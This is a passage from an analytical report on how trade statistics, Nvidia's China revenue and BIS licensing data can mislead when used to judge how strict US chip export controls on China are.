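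All six figures are also far above the amount of trade that needed a licence. BIS reported that 0.72% of US exports to China in 2022 were made under a licence, though this figure has problems too. Much of the gap arises because many goods on the control list need no licence for China, and because all trade under an HS code is counted if any product in it is on the list.

Few codes entered or left the sets as BIS amended its list. The researchers compared exports under the controlled codes to China with those to other countries and found no sign that controls had reduced exports to China. One explanation they suggest is that firms selling controlled items stopped exporting while firms selling uncontrolled items under the same ten-digit code sold more. Customs data cannot confirm or rule this out, because both kinds of firm report under that code. The study's data end in 2021, before the United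 States had controls written for AI chips.

### AI chips under computer codes

The problem is worse for AI chips because most of them aren't shipped as separate chips. Nvidia sells its data-centre processors mounted on boards or built into servers. Its public lookup page gives an ECCN and an HS code for each product, for information only. According to Tom's Hardware, the company puts its accelerators (boards with specialised AI chips) and graphics cards under 8473.30, a code for computer parts, and its servers under 8471.50, a code for computers. *NVIDIA Poised to Bypass U.S. Tariffs* (2025), by the Taiwanese market research firm TrendForce, adds 8471.80 for some of the servers. The January 2026 tariff uses the same three codes.

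Semiconductors have their own headings, 8541 and 8542, and most of the chip codes in Bonnet and colleagues' study come from them. McKinsey's chart has categories for integrated circuits, chip materials and chipmaking equipment, but none for computers or their parts. So the chart would have looked much the same even if Nvidia had exported every H100 from California to Shanghai until October 2022 and none afterwards.

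U.S. Customs and Border Protection's *NY N359764* (2026) classifies Nvidia's GB300 NVL72, a rack of AI servers containing 72 graphics processing units (GPUs, the chips that do the AI computation). The tariff codes listed in the ruling all belong to heading 8471, which covers computers, so the GPUs enter the country as part of a computer.

US import figures for September 2026 show that semiconductor imports have become a misleading measure of trade in AI hardware. Imports of capital goods rose by $11.6 billion from the previous month to a record $158 billion, driven by computers and computer accessories, while semiconductor imports fell by $1.2 billion (WAM's *US trade deficit narrows to US$105 billion in September* (2026)).

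Waugh (2026), in *Trade in AI-Related Products*, used a language model to sort US ten-digit product codes by their relevance to building and running AI data centres. The 645 codes rated highly relevant include cooling equipment and refined copper, and they made up 23% of US imports in 2025. Waugh warns against relying on a narrow set of semiconductor codes, which is good advice for studying how AI investment affects the trade deficit. But copper needs no AI chip licence, so the useful set for export controls is small and consists mostly of computer codes.

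### Chips that bypass US customs

US export statistics count goods that leave the United States, but the contract chipmaker TSMC makes Nvidia's H200 in Taiwan. If a chip goes straight from Taiwan to a Chinese buyer, Taiwanese customs record an export, Chinese customs record an import, and US customs record nothing. The foreign direct product rule still gives BIS authority over the sale. A ban on such chips can therefore cost Nvidia billions of dollars in sales without changing US export statistics.

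Taiwanese data are therefore more useful. Bonnet and colleagues find that Taiwan's chip exports to China fell more markedly after the autumn of 2022 than those of the United States or the EU. Taiwan supplied about 38% of China's chip imports in 2024. The timing of the fall fits the controls better than the US figures do, although the product codes still mix advanced chips with ordinary ones. The data also take some work to find, because the main United Nations trade database lists Taiwan under "Other Asia". Bonnet and colleagues got their monthly figures through an agreement between the EU's statistics office and Taiwanese customs.

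TrendForce reports that about 60% of US server imports in 2024 came from Mexico, where manufacturers assemble many of them. Mexico imported $28.4 billion of servers from Taiwan in the first half of 2026, compared with $15.1 billion in all of 2025, according to S&P Global (2026). An accelerator shipped from Taiwan to Mexico and then to Texas appears in the exports of Taiwan and Mexico and the imports of Mexico and the United States, so adding up exports across countries would count it twice.

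The Vanguard USA's *Nvidia Stops Shipping Licensed H200 Chips to China* (2026) reports that H200s sold to China under the US arrangement had to pass through the United States so that the government could collect the tariff. An H200 sold in 2026 should therefore appear in US trade data twice, first as an import from Taiwan and then as an export to China. An H20 that Nvidia shipped directly from Taiwan to China in 2024 would not appear at all. A rise in US exports to China under the computer codes in 2026 would indicate that some licensed chips had shipped, but it would greatly exaggerate the change since 2024 because the US data exclude the earlier sales.

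### Re-exports through Hong Kong

Countries also record a chip's route differently when it passes through a trading hub. Exporting countries generally record the last known destination, while importing countries record where the goods were made. When a Taiwanese chip goes to a dealer in Hong Kong and then to a factory in Shenzhen, Taiwan records an export to Hong Kong and China records an import from Taiwan. Hong Kong records an import from Taiwan and a re-export to the mainland.

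Hong Kong re-exported $124 billion of chips to the mainland between January and May 2026, or 52% of China's $239 billion of chip imports, up from about a third a decade earlier (The Next Web (2026), citing a Bloomberg review of official data). A supplier's recorded exports to China may therefore leave out many of its chips that reach Chinese users.

Bonnet and colleagues count Hong Kong and Macau as part of China. That is the better choice for chips, but it also counts goods that pass through the two territories to other countries. In October 2026 Hong Kong's exports to the mainland were 65% higher than a year earlier, while exports to Taiwan nearly tripled and those to Mexico more than tripled, according to RTTNews' *Hong Kong Trade Gap Narrows In October* (2026). The Hong Kong authorities attributed the overall growth to AI-related electronics.

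Hong Kong and mainland Chinese trade data can diverge widely even when everyone reports honestly, as the H200 shows. Reuters reported that around 600,000 of the chips were in Hong Kong in November 2026, awaiting permission to enter the mainland (Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026)). Several large Chinese internet companies had received only about 10,000 each. Tom's Hardware's *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China* had reported in August that Chinese regulators were telling buyers to keep most of their licensed chips in Hong Kong. Mainland import data would suggest that US controls were still blocking nearly everything, although Beijing was stopping the chips at the mainland border. Shipments to Hong Kong would give a picture closer to the truth about US policy, because they would include the many chips the United States had let through.

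### Reading the Malaysian figures

Malaysia was the most discussed case of 2025. Taiwan exported a record $2.74 billion of GPUs to Malaysia in April 2025, according to TrendForce's *Malaysia's April NVIDIA GPU Imports Hit Record USD 2.74B* (2025). The total for January to April was $6.45 billion, compared with $4.88 billion in all of 2024. Computer exports also jumped, reaching $1.87 billion in March, 366% more than a year earlier and 55,117% more than in March 2023, according to Tom's Hardware's *GPU imports to Malaysia surge by 3,400% in 2025* (2025).

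The surge is a useful signal because it was sudden, large and concentrated in the right kind of goods, but some of the reported numbers are less useful. An increase of 55,117% to $1.87 billion implies that the March 2023 figure was only about $3.4 million, so almost any new data centre would have produced a huge percentage increase. TrendForce also gives a different total for Taiwan's computer exports to Malaysia in March, $2.4 billion, probably because the two counts use different codes. Readers can't tell which figure to use for AI servers unless both sources list their codes. Tom's Hardware itself cautions that HS codes alone can't separate AI servers from cheap laptops.

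It helps to start with the narrowest codes that contain the goods. For Nvidia, these are 8473.30 for accelerators and 8471.50 and 8471.80 for servers. The analyst can add the chip headings separately to capture processors sold without a board.

The next check is to compare both trading partners' records. The headlines described Malaysian imports, but the figures came from Taiwan's export statistics, so they measure what Taiwanese exporters declared. Several explanations fit the figures. Malaysia was building data centres, and buyers had a reason to hurry before the AI Diffusion Rule's May deadline. Assemblers might also have put the parts into servers for other countries, or dealers might have sent them on to China.

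Malaysia's own records would help to separate these explanations. If Malaysian imports under the same codes matched Taiwan's exports, and Malaysian exports under those codes didn't rise, the hardware probably stayed in the country. If Malaysian exports under those codes to Hong Kong or Singapore rose a month or two later, much of it probably moved on. The Department of Statistics Malaysia reports that exports of all goods to Hong Kong grew in the year to December 2025 while exports to China and Singapore fell, but these totals are too broad to show whether the hardware was re-exported.

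Trading partners' records normally differ by a few per cent, because import values usually include freight and insurance while export values don't, and because goods that leave in one month may arrive in the next. A persistent gap of half the trade suggests re-exports or different product codes. Comparing the records can't detect a false buyer or destination if both countries' records contain it. Taipei Times (2025) reports that Singapore charged three men with misleading Dell and Super Micro about who would end up with servers that went on to Malaysia.

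### Unit values and rented computing

Higher prices can also raise dollar totals. The Hong Kong Census and Statistics Department's *External merchandise trade statistics for July 2026* (2026) gives a 53.4% rise in the value of exports in June 2026 over a year earlier. Export volume rose 34.3% (The Standard, 2026), so prices had risen by about 14%. Price increases accounted for more than a third of the growth in value. Among the main destinations, prices rose most for exports to the mainland.

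Unit values, or dollars divided by the number of items, help separate prices from quantities and expensive products from cheap ones. Suppose trade under one product code consists of 10,000 ordinary graphics cards at $500 each and 1,000 AI accelerators at $25,000 each, for a total of $30 million and an average of about $2,727 per item. If a ban then stops the accelerator trade while sales of ordinary cards grow to 60,000, the total is still $30 million, but the average falls to $500.

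If the analyst knows both prices, the unit value also gives the mix. With an average price v, an ordinary price p and an accelerator price P, accelerators make up this share of the items:

(v − p) / (P − p)

In the example before the ban, the formula gives 9.1%, or 1,000 of the 11,000 items. The result is sensitive to errors in the assumed accelerator price. If accelerators sold for $30,000 and the analyst assumed $25,000, the estimate would be about 1,200 accelerators, 20% too many. For servers, one "item" may be a basic machine or a rack with 72 GPUs, so the number of items is hard to interpret without the price. Value per kilogram is a useful second check where customs offices publish weights, because a rack weighs far more than a single server.

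Even a perfect count of accelerators would not show who uses them. When a Chinese company rents computing power in Malaysia, trade statistics record servers moving between Taiwan and Malaysia, and China imports no goods. According to The Vanguard USA, the investment bank Jefferies forecast that the November 2026 remote-access rule might cost Nvidia between $44 billion and $62 billion in data-centre revenue the next year. The forecast is uncertain and covers more than rental to Chinese firms, and Nvidia said that demand from other customers would make up the loss. But the low end is more than twice the $16 billion of US exports in McKinsey's chart for 2024.

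## Company revenue from China: the case of Nvidia

Nvidia's revenue from China includes chips shipped directly from Taiwan to Chinese buyers, which do not appear in US customs data. The company makes most of the chips that the US controls target, and it publishes its revenue by region every quarter. Investors and journalists therefore watch the China figure closely, and many read a fall as evidence that the controls are having an effect.

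Nvidia's reported revenue from China covers all its products, including gaming cards, workstation graphics, car computers and networking equipment, much of which needs no licence for China. Nvidia doesn't publish a regular series for AI chips sold to China, though its quarterly reports sometimes give an amount. The company has also changed how it decides which sales to count as Chinese.

### Which sales count as Chinese

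Until 2025, Nvidia assigned revenue to the country where it sent the bill. In the quarter from August to October 2025, it switched to the country where the customer has its headquarters. Nvidia's *Segment Information* (2026) also reports the two previous years on the new basis.

Nvidia's fiscal years end in late January, so fiscal 2025 is roughly calendar 2024. Its China revenue that year was $17.1 billion by billing location, according to *NVIDIA Corporation's Revenue by Region*, a page from the data aggregator Bullfincher, and $25.0 billion by customer headquarters. The second figure is 46% higher, though both classify the same sales.

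Much of the difference comes from Singapore. Nvidia billed $23.7 billion there in fiscal 2025, or 18% of its revenue, but reported in its annual report that shipments to Singapore were less than 2%. Many multinational companies handle their invoices in Singapore and take delivery elsewhere. When revenue is assigned by customers' headquarters, all countries other than the United States, Taiwan and China together accounted for only $4.4 billion, so at least $19.3 billion of the Singapore billing was to companies based in those three places. Ordinary invoicing can produce the large Singapore figure, so it is weak evidence of smuggling, but it doesn't rule smuggling out.

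The headquarters basis is closer to how US rules define a Chinese buyer, because the licence requirement BIS introduced in 2023 also depends on where a company is headquartered. However, it covers only Nvidia's direct customers, such as server makers, distributors and cloud companies. In its report for May to July 2026, Nvidia (2026) cautions that the end customer and the shipping location may be different from the direct customer's headquarters. If a Chinese internet company buys its servers from a Taiwanese manufacturer, Nvidia's sales to that manufacturer count as revenue from Taiwan. Sales to a server maker based in Hong Kong count as revenue from China, even if the servers are for a German bank.

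Nvidia's sales are also so concentrated that one buyer's purchasing arrangements can change a regional sales total. Three direct customers accounted for about 36% of its revenue between August and October 2026, according to Libnanews' *Nvidia* (2026).

### Dollars and shares since fiscal 2023

The table's billing-basis figures come from Bullfincher, and its headquarters-basis figures come from Nvidia. The last column lists the main US rules on the chips Nvidia could sell to China.

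| Period | Basis | China revenue ($bn) | Share of Nvidia's total | US rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fiscal 2023 | Billing | 5.8 | 21.5% | October 2022 rule in the last four months |
| Fiscal 2025 | Billing | 17.1 | 13.1% | 2023 rule; H20 needs no licence |
| Fiscal 2024 | Headquarters | 12.3 | 20.2% | October 2022 rule, then 2023 rule |
| Fiscal 2025 | Headquarters | 25.0 | 19.2% | 2023 rule; H20 needs no licence |
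| Fiscal 2026 | Headquarters | 19.7 | 9.1% | H20 needs a licence from April 2025 |
| – February to April 2025 | Headquarters | 9.7 | 21.9% | H20 needs a licence from April |
| – May to July 2025 | Headquarters | 4.0 | 8.5% | H20 needs a licence |
| – August 2025 to January 2026 | Headquarters | 6.0 | 4.8% | Some H20 licences granted |
| February to April 2026 | Headquarters | 4.6 | 5.6% | H200 reviewed case by case |
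| May to July 2026 | Headquarters | 7.9 | 8.2% | H200 reviewed case by case |

(Bullfincher gives China's share in fiscal 2023 as 27.5%, but $5.8 billion is 21.5% of the $27.0 billion that Nvidia reported for the year.)

Between fiscal 2023 and fiscal 2025, Nvidia's China revenue on the billing basis almost tripled, but its share of the total fell by more than a third because sales in the rest of the world grew more than fivefold. The rise in revenue could be read as a sign that the controls were loose or loosening, and the fall in share as a sign that they were tightening. The rules did tighten over that period, so the share moved in the expected direction. But it would also have fallen under unchanged rules if American companies had increased their data centre spending faster than Chinese ones.

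Nvidia's China revenue and China's share of its total revenue also diverge, though less sharply, when sales are assigned by customer headquarters. On this basis, China revenue doubled from fiscal 2024 to fiscal 2025, the first full year under the tighter 2023 rule, while China's share fell by one percentage point.

In fiscal 2026, Nvidia's revenue from Chinese customers fell 21%, and their share of its total revenue fell by more than half. Most of the fall in the share came from growth in sales elsewhere. If sales to Chinese customers had stayed at $25.0 billion, that growth would still have reduced their share from 19.2% to 11.3%.

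Mixing the two bases can easily give the wrong sign. Comparing the $17.1 billion in China revenue that Nvidia originally reported for fiscal 2025 with the $19.7 billion for fiscal 2026 gives a 15% increase, but revenue fell when both years are measured on the same basis.

In the most recent figures, China revenue and China's share of total revenue again moved in opposite directions. From May to July 2026, the revenue was almost twice as high as a year earlier, but the share was slightly lower. US policy had loosened in the meantime, so this time revenue moved in the expected direction, but sales of individual products show that it rose mostly for other reasons.

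### Chips designed to fit the limits

Nvidia's China revenue is hard to interpret largely because it includes sales of the H800 and the H20, which Nvidia designed to stay under the US limits. Revenue from the H800 in 2023 and the H20 in 2024 was evidence of what the rules still allowed. It provides little information about the chips they blocked, because a customer who wanted an H100 and bought an H20 instead still added to Nvidia's China revenue.

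The H20 belongs to Nvidia's Hopper generation, along with the H100, H800 and H200. Fortune's *Nvidia blows past revenue targets and forecasts continued strong demand* (2025) reports that the United States has barred sales of the more advanced Blackwell chips to China. Hopper sales to China are therefore the best measure of Nvidia's legal AI chip trade there that its accounts provide. They were $4.6 billion between February and April 2025, almost half of Nvidia's China revenue that quarter, even though the H20 licence requirement took effect before the quarter ended.

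Nvidia shipped no Hopper data-centre chips to China from February to April 2026, according to its *Form 10-Q* (2026). Its China revenue that quarter was still $4.6 billion. A reader who saw only the total could have thought that a substantial AI chip trade was continuing.

In the next quarter, China revenue rose to $7.9 billion, while Hopper shipments to China were less than 1% of data-centre revenue, or under $0.9 billion. At least $7.0 billion must have come from something else. It can't plausibly all have been gaming cards and similar products, because Nvidia's Edge Computing business, which covers PCs, games consoles, workstations, robots and cars, sold only $7.2 billion worldwide, and Chinese customers would have had to buy 97% of that. Much of it was probably networking equipment, or data-centre systems that server makers based in China or Hong Kong bought for customers in other countries.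 Nvidia doesn't provide a breakdown that would confirm this.

### The H20 write-down

When the United States began to require a licence for the H20, Nvidia had chips in stock and orders with suppliers that it could no longer use. It took a $4.5 billion charge for them in the quarter that ended in April 2025. The charge covers only those chips and orders, although it is sometimes quoted as the cost of the control.

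The charge covers the production cost of the H20s Nvidia had already made or ordered and excludes the sales it would have made later. It was large partly because the H20 was built for one market and few customers elsewhere wanted it. It also depended on how much warning Nvidia had. If BIS had announced the same requirement six months in advance, Nvidia could have sold or cancelled most of the stock, and the charge would have been small even though the restriction would have been just as strict. A write-down is therefore good evidence that a rule was sudden and stopped sales the company had expected to make.

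Nvidia took a smaller charge of $0.4 billion on the H200 in the first half of fiscal 2027. It explained both charges in almost the same words, saying that demand for the product had "diminished". The cause in 2025 was a US licence requirement, but in 2026 the United States had granted licences, and Nvidia attributes the shortfall in sales to Chinese government restrictions.

### The government's share of sales

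The US government has twice asked for a share of chip sales to China. In August 2025, the Trump administration said that Nvidia and AMD would give it 15% of their revenue from the H20 and AMD's comparable MI308 in return for licences. Nvidia sold only about $60 million of H20s under the licences it received that month, according to its annual report (Nvidia 2026). A 15% share would have been about $9 million on those sales, compared with $690 million on the $4.6 billion of Hopper chips that Nvidia sold to China between February and April.

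The US government collects its 25% share of H200 sales as a tariff when the chips pass through the United States. Nvidia counts tariffs as a production cost, so the tariff reduces its profit but not its reported China revenue.

Nvidia says it has been unable to pass any of the tariff on to its customers, but its margins are large enough to absorb it. Production costs take up only about a quarter of Nvidia's revenue. If the H200 is typical, a chip that sells for $100 costs $25 to make, and a 25% tariff on the full price would still leave a profit of $50. As long as Nvidia absorbs the tariff, Chinese buyers don't pay more and have no reason to buy less, so the tariff doesn't make the control more stringent.

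### Forecasts that leave out China

Nvidia has assumed no data-centre computing revenue from China in its forecasts since at least November 2025. Nvidia (2026) used this assumption in February 2026, a month after BIS moved the H200 to case-by-case review, and the company kept it in May, August and November. The assumption therefore stayed the same when US policy changed from near-certain refusal of licences to granting some.

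The assumption is also a poor prediction of sales. In August, Nvidia (2026) forecast revenue of $108 billion for the following quarter, assuming no revenue from data-centre chips sold to China. Actual revenue was $115.8 billion, including $2.4 billion from licensed Hopper products sold to China, according to Financial Express. Nvidia left out sales that either government could stop at short notice, which is prudent when a missed forecast can hurt the share price.

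Nvidia's assumption of no revenue from China covers only computing products for data centres, so networking equipment and gaming cards may still bring in billions of dollars. In November, Mint's *Nvidia Q3 results FY27* (2026) reported a revenue forecast of $130 billion on the same assumption. This time the assumption matched Nvidia's plans, because the company had stopped shipping licensed Hopper chips to China.

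### Why sales fell

US refusal to allow sales is the best explanation for the collapse in Nvidia's China revenue in mid-2025. That revenue fell by $5.7 billion from one quarter to the next, just after the H20 licence requirement took effect. If Hopper sales went from $4.6 billion to zero, their loss accounts for four fifths of the drop. Nvidia's revenue from the rest of the world rose by 24% over the same period, so a general slump in demand can't explain the fall. Stockpiling before the rule may have exaggerated it.

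US licence refusals explain less of Nvidia's low China revenue after August 2025, when the United States started granting H20 licences. The licences covered only some products and customers, but $60 million of sales is still tiny compared with earlier sales. By 2026, Nvidia also had licences to sell H200s but could not use them because of Chinese restrictions. US rules still capped the quantity, but the Chinese restrictions limited sales more.

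Chinese regulators have also pressured Nvidia for complying with the US controls. According to Game Industry Library's *Nvidia 10-K FY2025 February 2026* (2026), they preliminarily found that supplying weakened chips to China broke the conditions of their approval for Nvidia's purchase of Mellanox, a networking company. Nvidia could face fines and restrictions on its business in China. If that discourages it from designing another chip for China, the US controls will have reduced trade indirectly, through the Chinese regulators' response.

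The effect of competition from Chinese chipmakers is harder to separate from that of official instructions to buy domestic chips, because those instructions also increase domestic chipmakers' sales. In November 2025, Nvidia's management blamed disappointing Chinese orders on both geopolitics and growing competition, according to Alpha Spread's *NVIDIA Corp*, a summary of the company's earnings call. Hundreds of thousands of H200s later waited in Hong Kong for permission to enter the mainland, which suggests that many Chinese companies still wanted Nvidia's chips. Beijing would have had less need to intervene if domestic chips had been just as good.

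A shortage of chips could also reduce sales to China, since Nvidia would have reason to send scarce supplies to customers whose orders neither government can block. Nvidia reported supply constraints in the summer of 2026 as it prepared to sell two generations of data-centre systems at once. These constraints don't explain the weak H200 sales in the first half of the year, when Nvidia was writing off surplus H200 stock. Nvidia has not explained its decision in November to stop shipping licensed Hopper chips, and supply constraints might have contributed to it.

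### Nvidia's share of the Chinese market

The best-known estimates of Nvidia's share of China's AI chip market come from its chief executive, Jensen Huang. In May 2025 he said the share had fallen from 95% to 50% in four years, and in October he said it had gone from 95% to zero. Huang had an interest in making the loss sound large, because he was lobbying for permission to sell to China and arguing that keeping American companies out would help their Chinese competitors.

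His figures are compatible with the revenue data. Nvidia's share of the market could halve while its China revenue tripled because the market was growing so quickly. The share of zero referred only to AI chips, and Nvidia was still selling other products in China. The share did not stay at zero, since Nvidia made $2.4 billion of licensed sales a year later.

Even an accurate market share would be a misleading measure of stringency. Suppose Chinese companies buy 100 AI chips a year, 95 from Nvidia and five from domestic suppliers, and a control then stops 50 of Nvidia's sales. If domestic suppliers can't make any more, Chinese companies end up with 50 chips and Nvidia's share is 90%. If domestic suppliers replace all the missing chips with equally good ones, Chinese companies still have 100 and Nvidia's share is 45%. The share falls much further when the control does buyers no harm. A collapse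 in Nvidia's share is a reason to worry about its business and the growth of its rivals, but it may mean that the control has become less binding.

### AMD and the equipment makers

AMD's experience in 2025 resembled Nvidia's on a smaller scale. The US government imposed a licence requirement on AMD's MI308 at the same time as on Nvidia's H20, and AMD warned of charges of up to $800 million for inventory and purchase commitments.

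The makers of chipmaking equipment saw the opposite. ASML, the Dutch company that supplies the most advanced machines for printing circuits onto chips, made about 14% of its sales in China in 2022 and about 36% in 2024, even though Dutch and American controls on its products tightened over the same period. Chinese chipmakers could still buy many of its older machines, and the prospect of further restrictions gave them a reason to buy early. ASML's China revenue rose both in dollars and as a share of sales, so anyone relying on either measure would have wrongly concluded that the controls were getting looser.

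## Licensing statistics: how much is licensed, approved, refused and shipped

Nvidia's revenue from China can fall because US officials refuse licences, because Beijing blocks imports or because customers buy elsewhere. BIS's licensing records are a more direct measure of US officials' decisions. They cover the value of exports shipped under licence, the applications BIS approves, denies or returns, and the time exporters wait for an answer. Critics and defenders of BIS often draw different conclusions from the same records because they divide by different totals.

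### The share of exports under licence

US companies exported $153.8 billion of goods to China in 2022, according to BIS, and $1.1 billion of that, or 0.72%, moved under a BIS licence. The licensed share of US exports to the whole world was about 0.4%. These shares leave out every sale that officials refuse or exporters never attempt, so they don't show that the controls have little effect on trade with China, or that the United States treats China almost twice as strictly as other countries.

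The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Statistical Analysis of U.S. Trade with the World*, which covers 2020, lists military aircraft and their parts as the largest licensed category by value and spacecraft as the second largest. The United States has banned arms sales to China since 1989, and Congress requires officials to refuse exports of satellite and space equipment to China. These goods therefore raise the licensed share of exports to countries that can buy them and add almost nothing to China's share, even though the rules for China are much stricter.

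The choice of denominator matters too. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2022), a briefing for members of Congress, gives enough 2020 figures to calculate several different shares.

| Measure, 2020 | Amounts | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Exports to China that were on the control list | $22.6bn of $124.6bn | 18.1% |
| Control-list exports that needed a licence | $478m of $22.6bn | 2.1% |
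| The same licensed exports as a share of all exports to China | $478m of $124.6bn | 0.38% |
| Licence applications that BIS reviewed, compared with all exports to China | $112bn against $124.6bn | 90% |

All four figures are correct, and they range from less than half a per cent to nine tenths. The 18.1% is the share of trade that has a control code, and most of those goods, including ordinary computers and telecoms equipment, can go to China without a licence. It is slightly below the lowest estimate that Deseatnicov and colleagues reached by matching control codes to product codes, which suggests that their broader matches, at 40%, included a lot of uncontrolled trade.

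The 90% is harder to understand, because companies applied to sell China goods worth almost as much as all US exports to China but shipped less than half a billion dollars under licence. One reason for the gap is that a licence usually lasts four years, so an application made in 2020 could cover sales up to 2024. Another is that applications include foreign-made goods, which US export statistics leave out. BIS also refuses some applications, and exporters don't use every licence they get.

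The reported licensed share of exports to China rose from 0.38% in 2020 to 0.72% in 2022, but some of the increase may come from a change in definition. The Congressional Research Service's 2020 figure counts only licences for goods on the control list. BIS's 2022 figure may also include sales of ordinary goods to companies on the Entity List, which need licences too.

By BIS's figures, licensed exports to all countries changed little as a share of total US exports from 2016 to 2020, staying between 0.35% and 0.50% each year. During that period, the US government put Huawei, China's largest telecoms equipment maker, and SMIC, its largest contract chipmaker, on the Entity List. The share rose from 0.38% to 0.46% in 2020, but more than three quarters of that increase came from the pandemic, which cut total exports by 13%. Licensed exports grew by less than 5% that year.

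More recent BIS reports suggest that licensing activity has fallen. BIS processed nearly 20% fewer applications in 2025 than in 2023, according to Zheng's *Stagnated American export licensing regime eroding competitiveness with China*, a survey report for the US-China Business Council. This would tend to reduce the licensed share, whether exporters applied less or officials worked more slowly.

### Approval rates and returned applications

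The approval rate measures more directly how officials apply the rules, but it also depends on how one counts applications that BIS neither approves nor denies. BIS can return an application without a decision if the exporter supplies too little information or supplies it too late.

CSET, a technology-policy centre at Georgetown University, calculated approval rates for exports to China from fiscal 2018 to fiscal 2022 (the US government's fiscal year ends in September). BIS approved about 93% of the applications it either approved or denied, but only 73% of all applications, including those it returned. These averages imply that BIS returned roughly four applications for every one it denied.

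Whether 73% or 93% is the better figure depends on what exporters did next. A company that sends in the missing documents and gets its licence a month later has only been delayed, but one that gives up has in effect been refused. BIS doesn't publish how often each happens, so the two figures are best treated as the ends of a range.

Worldwide, BIS approved 86.4% of applications in 2020, denied 1.1% and returned 12.5%. Excluding returned applications, the approval rate was almost 99%. The approval rate for China was below average in fiscal 2022, when the US government approved 69.9% of applications and denied or returned 30.1%, according to testimony reported by Shepardson (2023).

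The approval rate can change when companies apply for different products, even if officials treat each product as before. In 2020 the government moved many firearms from the State Department's munitions list to BIS's control list, which brought BIS 7,728 new applications, and it approved 95% of them. The worldwide approval rate rose from 85.5% in 2019 to 86.4% in 2020, but fell to 84.3% when these applications are excluded. Total applications rose by more than 5,000, while applications for goods other than firearms fell by about 2,500.

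### Who applies, and for what

Approval rates are high mainly because companies choose which applications to make. CSET points out that applying is expensive and slow, with an average processing time of 79 days in fiscal 2022, so firms that expect a refusal seldom apply. BIS makes its decisions easier to predict by publishing a review policy for each company it adds to the Entity List.

Suppose exporters have 100 possible sales to China and officials would allow 60 of them. Exporters can guess the outcome fairly well, so they apply for 65 licences and get 60, an approval rate of 92%. The government then tightens its policy so that officials would allow only 20. Exporters now apply for 22 and get 20. The approval rate falls only to 91%, although two thirds of the sales that used to go ahead have stopped.

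High approval rates are also normal for goods widely seen as tightly controlled. CSET notes that the State Department office that licenses weapons exports approved 81% of applications in fiscal 2021 and denied 0.7%.

The approval rate also combines applications of very different importance. Many are for "EAR99" goods, which are subject to BIS's authority but aren't on the control list, and need a licence only because of who is buying them or why. BIS said some of the Huawei applications it approved were for exercise equipment and office furniture, according to Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Releases Licensing Data, Says It Revoked 8 Huawei-Related Licenses This Year* (2024). If BIS approved nine applications for exercise equipment and refused one for advanced chips, its approval rate would be 90%.

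EAR99 goods were also the most common category among refusals. They were involved in 110 of the 415 applications that BIS denied worldwide in 2020, compared with 31 for electronic components under code 3A001. Officials evidently refused some ordinary goods because of the buyer, so a researcher couldn't isolate the sensitive cases from denials alone. CSET says BIS does not release application data by level of sensitivity, which would allow a better comparison.

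### The jump after Huawei and SMIC

Applications to BIS involving Chinese companies on the Entity List rose from five in 2018 to 1,751 in 2021, when they made up about 28% of all applications for China. BIS attributes most of the increase to the listings of Huawei in 2019 and SMIC in 2020, because both companies bought so much from abroad. In 2020 BIS also extended its authority over Huawei's purchases to foreign-made consumer goods that it had never regulated.

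The value of applications rose even faster. BIS reviewed $6.9 billion of licence applications for exports to China in 2019 and $112 billion in 2020, according to the Congressional Research Service. In fiscal 2022 it reviewed $204.8 billion, which was 61% of the value of applications worldwide but 12% of the number. The average application for China was worth about $45 million, compared with about $4 million for the rest of the world.

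These increases came from tighter rules. Before the listing, a US company could sell Huawei most ordinary parts without a licence, so the sales did not appear in licensing statistics. Afterwards the same sale needed an application and, if BIS approved it, added to the value of licences for sales to Chinese companies. A rise in approved licences can therefore be a sign that the government has extended controls to more trade.

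The value of refused applications also rose. A second CSET note reports that BIS denied $291.6 million of applications for China in fiscal 2021, up from $0.69 million in fiscal 2020. These figures are almost certainly billions mislabeled as millions. CSET's first note puts the applications reviewed in fiscal 2022 at $204.8 billion, hundreds of times too large to fit with the second note's totals as printed. The Congressional Research Service puts denials in calendar 2020 at $471 million, which is fairly close to $0.69 billion but far from $0.69 million.

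The value of refused license applications doesn't measure how much trade the controls prevented in a given year. If the reported figure is in billions, the value BIS refused in fiscal 2021 was almost twice the value of all US exports to China in 2022. Applications give exporters' own estimates of up to four years of sales, including goods made outside the United States, and several suppliers may apply to fill the same customer's order.

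The share of applications approved doesn't show how much BIS approved by value. CSET found that BIS denied more by value than it approved in fiscal 2021, even though the approval rate by number was only slightly lower than the year before. BIS's data on Entity List companies in China from 2018 to 2023 show the same pattern. BIS approved 2,641 of 3,934 applications, or 67%. The approved applications were worth about $335 billion and those it denied, revoked or returned were worth about $545 billion, so it approved only 38% by value. The average value was about $127 million for approved applications and about $420 million for the rest.

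Quoted percentages sometimes mix shares of the number of applications with shares of their dollar value. The Congressional Research Service writes that BIS denied "2.2% ($471 million)" of the $112 billion it reviewed in 2020. $471 million is 0.4% of $112 billion, so the 2.2% is presumably a share of the number of applications.

CSET cautions against comparing years directly because the US government stopped treating Hong Kong separately from China in 2020, and BIS later merged the two in its licensing data. CSET recalculated the earlier years to match and found an average difference of 6%.

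### The dispute over Entity List approvals

Republicans on the House Foreign Affairs Committee have used these data to argue that BIS is too lenient. The committee released figures for Huawei and SMIC in October 2021. Between November 2020 and April 2021, BIS approved 113 licences for sales to Huawei worth $61.4 billion and returned 48 applications worth $29.8 billion. For SMIC, it approved 188 licences worth $41.9 billion and returned 17 applications worth $1.2 billion.

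The House Foreign Affairs Committee released another set of licensing data in early 2023, covering the first three months of 2022. In *McCaul Shares Updated Data on Tech Transferred to Blacklisted Chinese Companies*, its chairman, Michael McCaul, called it "unacceptable" that BIS had approved licences worth over $23 billion for blacklisted Chinese companies. CSET quotes him as saying that BIS denied only 8% of the applications.

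BIS published a reply, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Information to Accompany House Foreign Affairs Committee document* (2023). It argued that:

- Exporters mostly submit applications they expect BIS to approve.
- Most of the licences were for EAR99 and other goods that posed no significant security concern.
- A company on the Entity List may be only an intermediary in a sale, so it won't necessarily receive the goods.
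- Licences are generally valid for four years, and exporters leave many of them partly unused.
- The totals leave out the conditions BIS attaches to licences and the returned applications that nobody refiled.

The value of approved licences is very unlikely to be a good guide to trade. BIS approved over $100 billion of sales to Huawei and SMIC in six months, but US exports to all of China under BIS licences were worth only $1.1 billion in 2022. Some of the gap is foreign-made goods that US export statistics exclude, so the comparison doesn't show how much Huawei and SMIC received.

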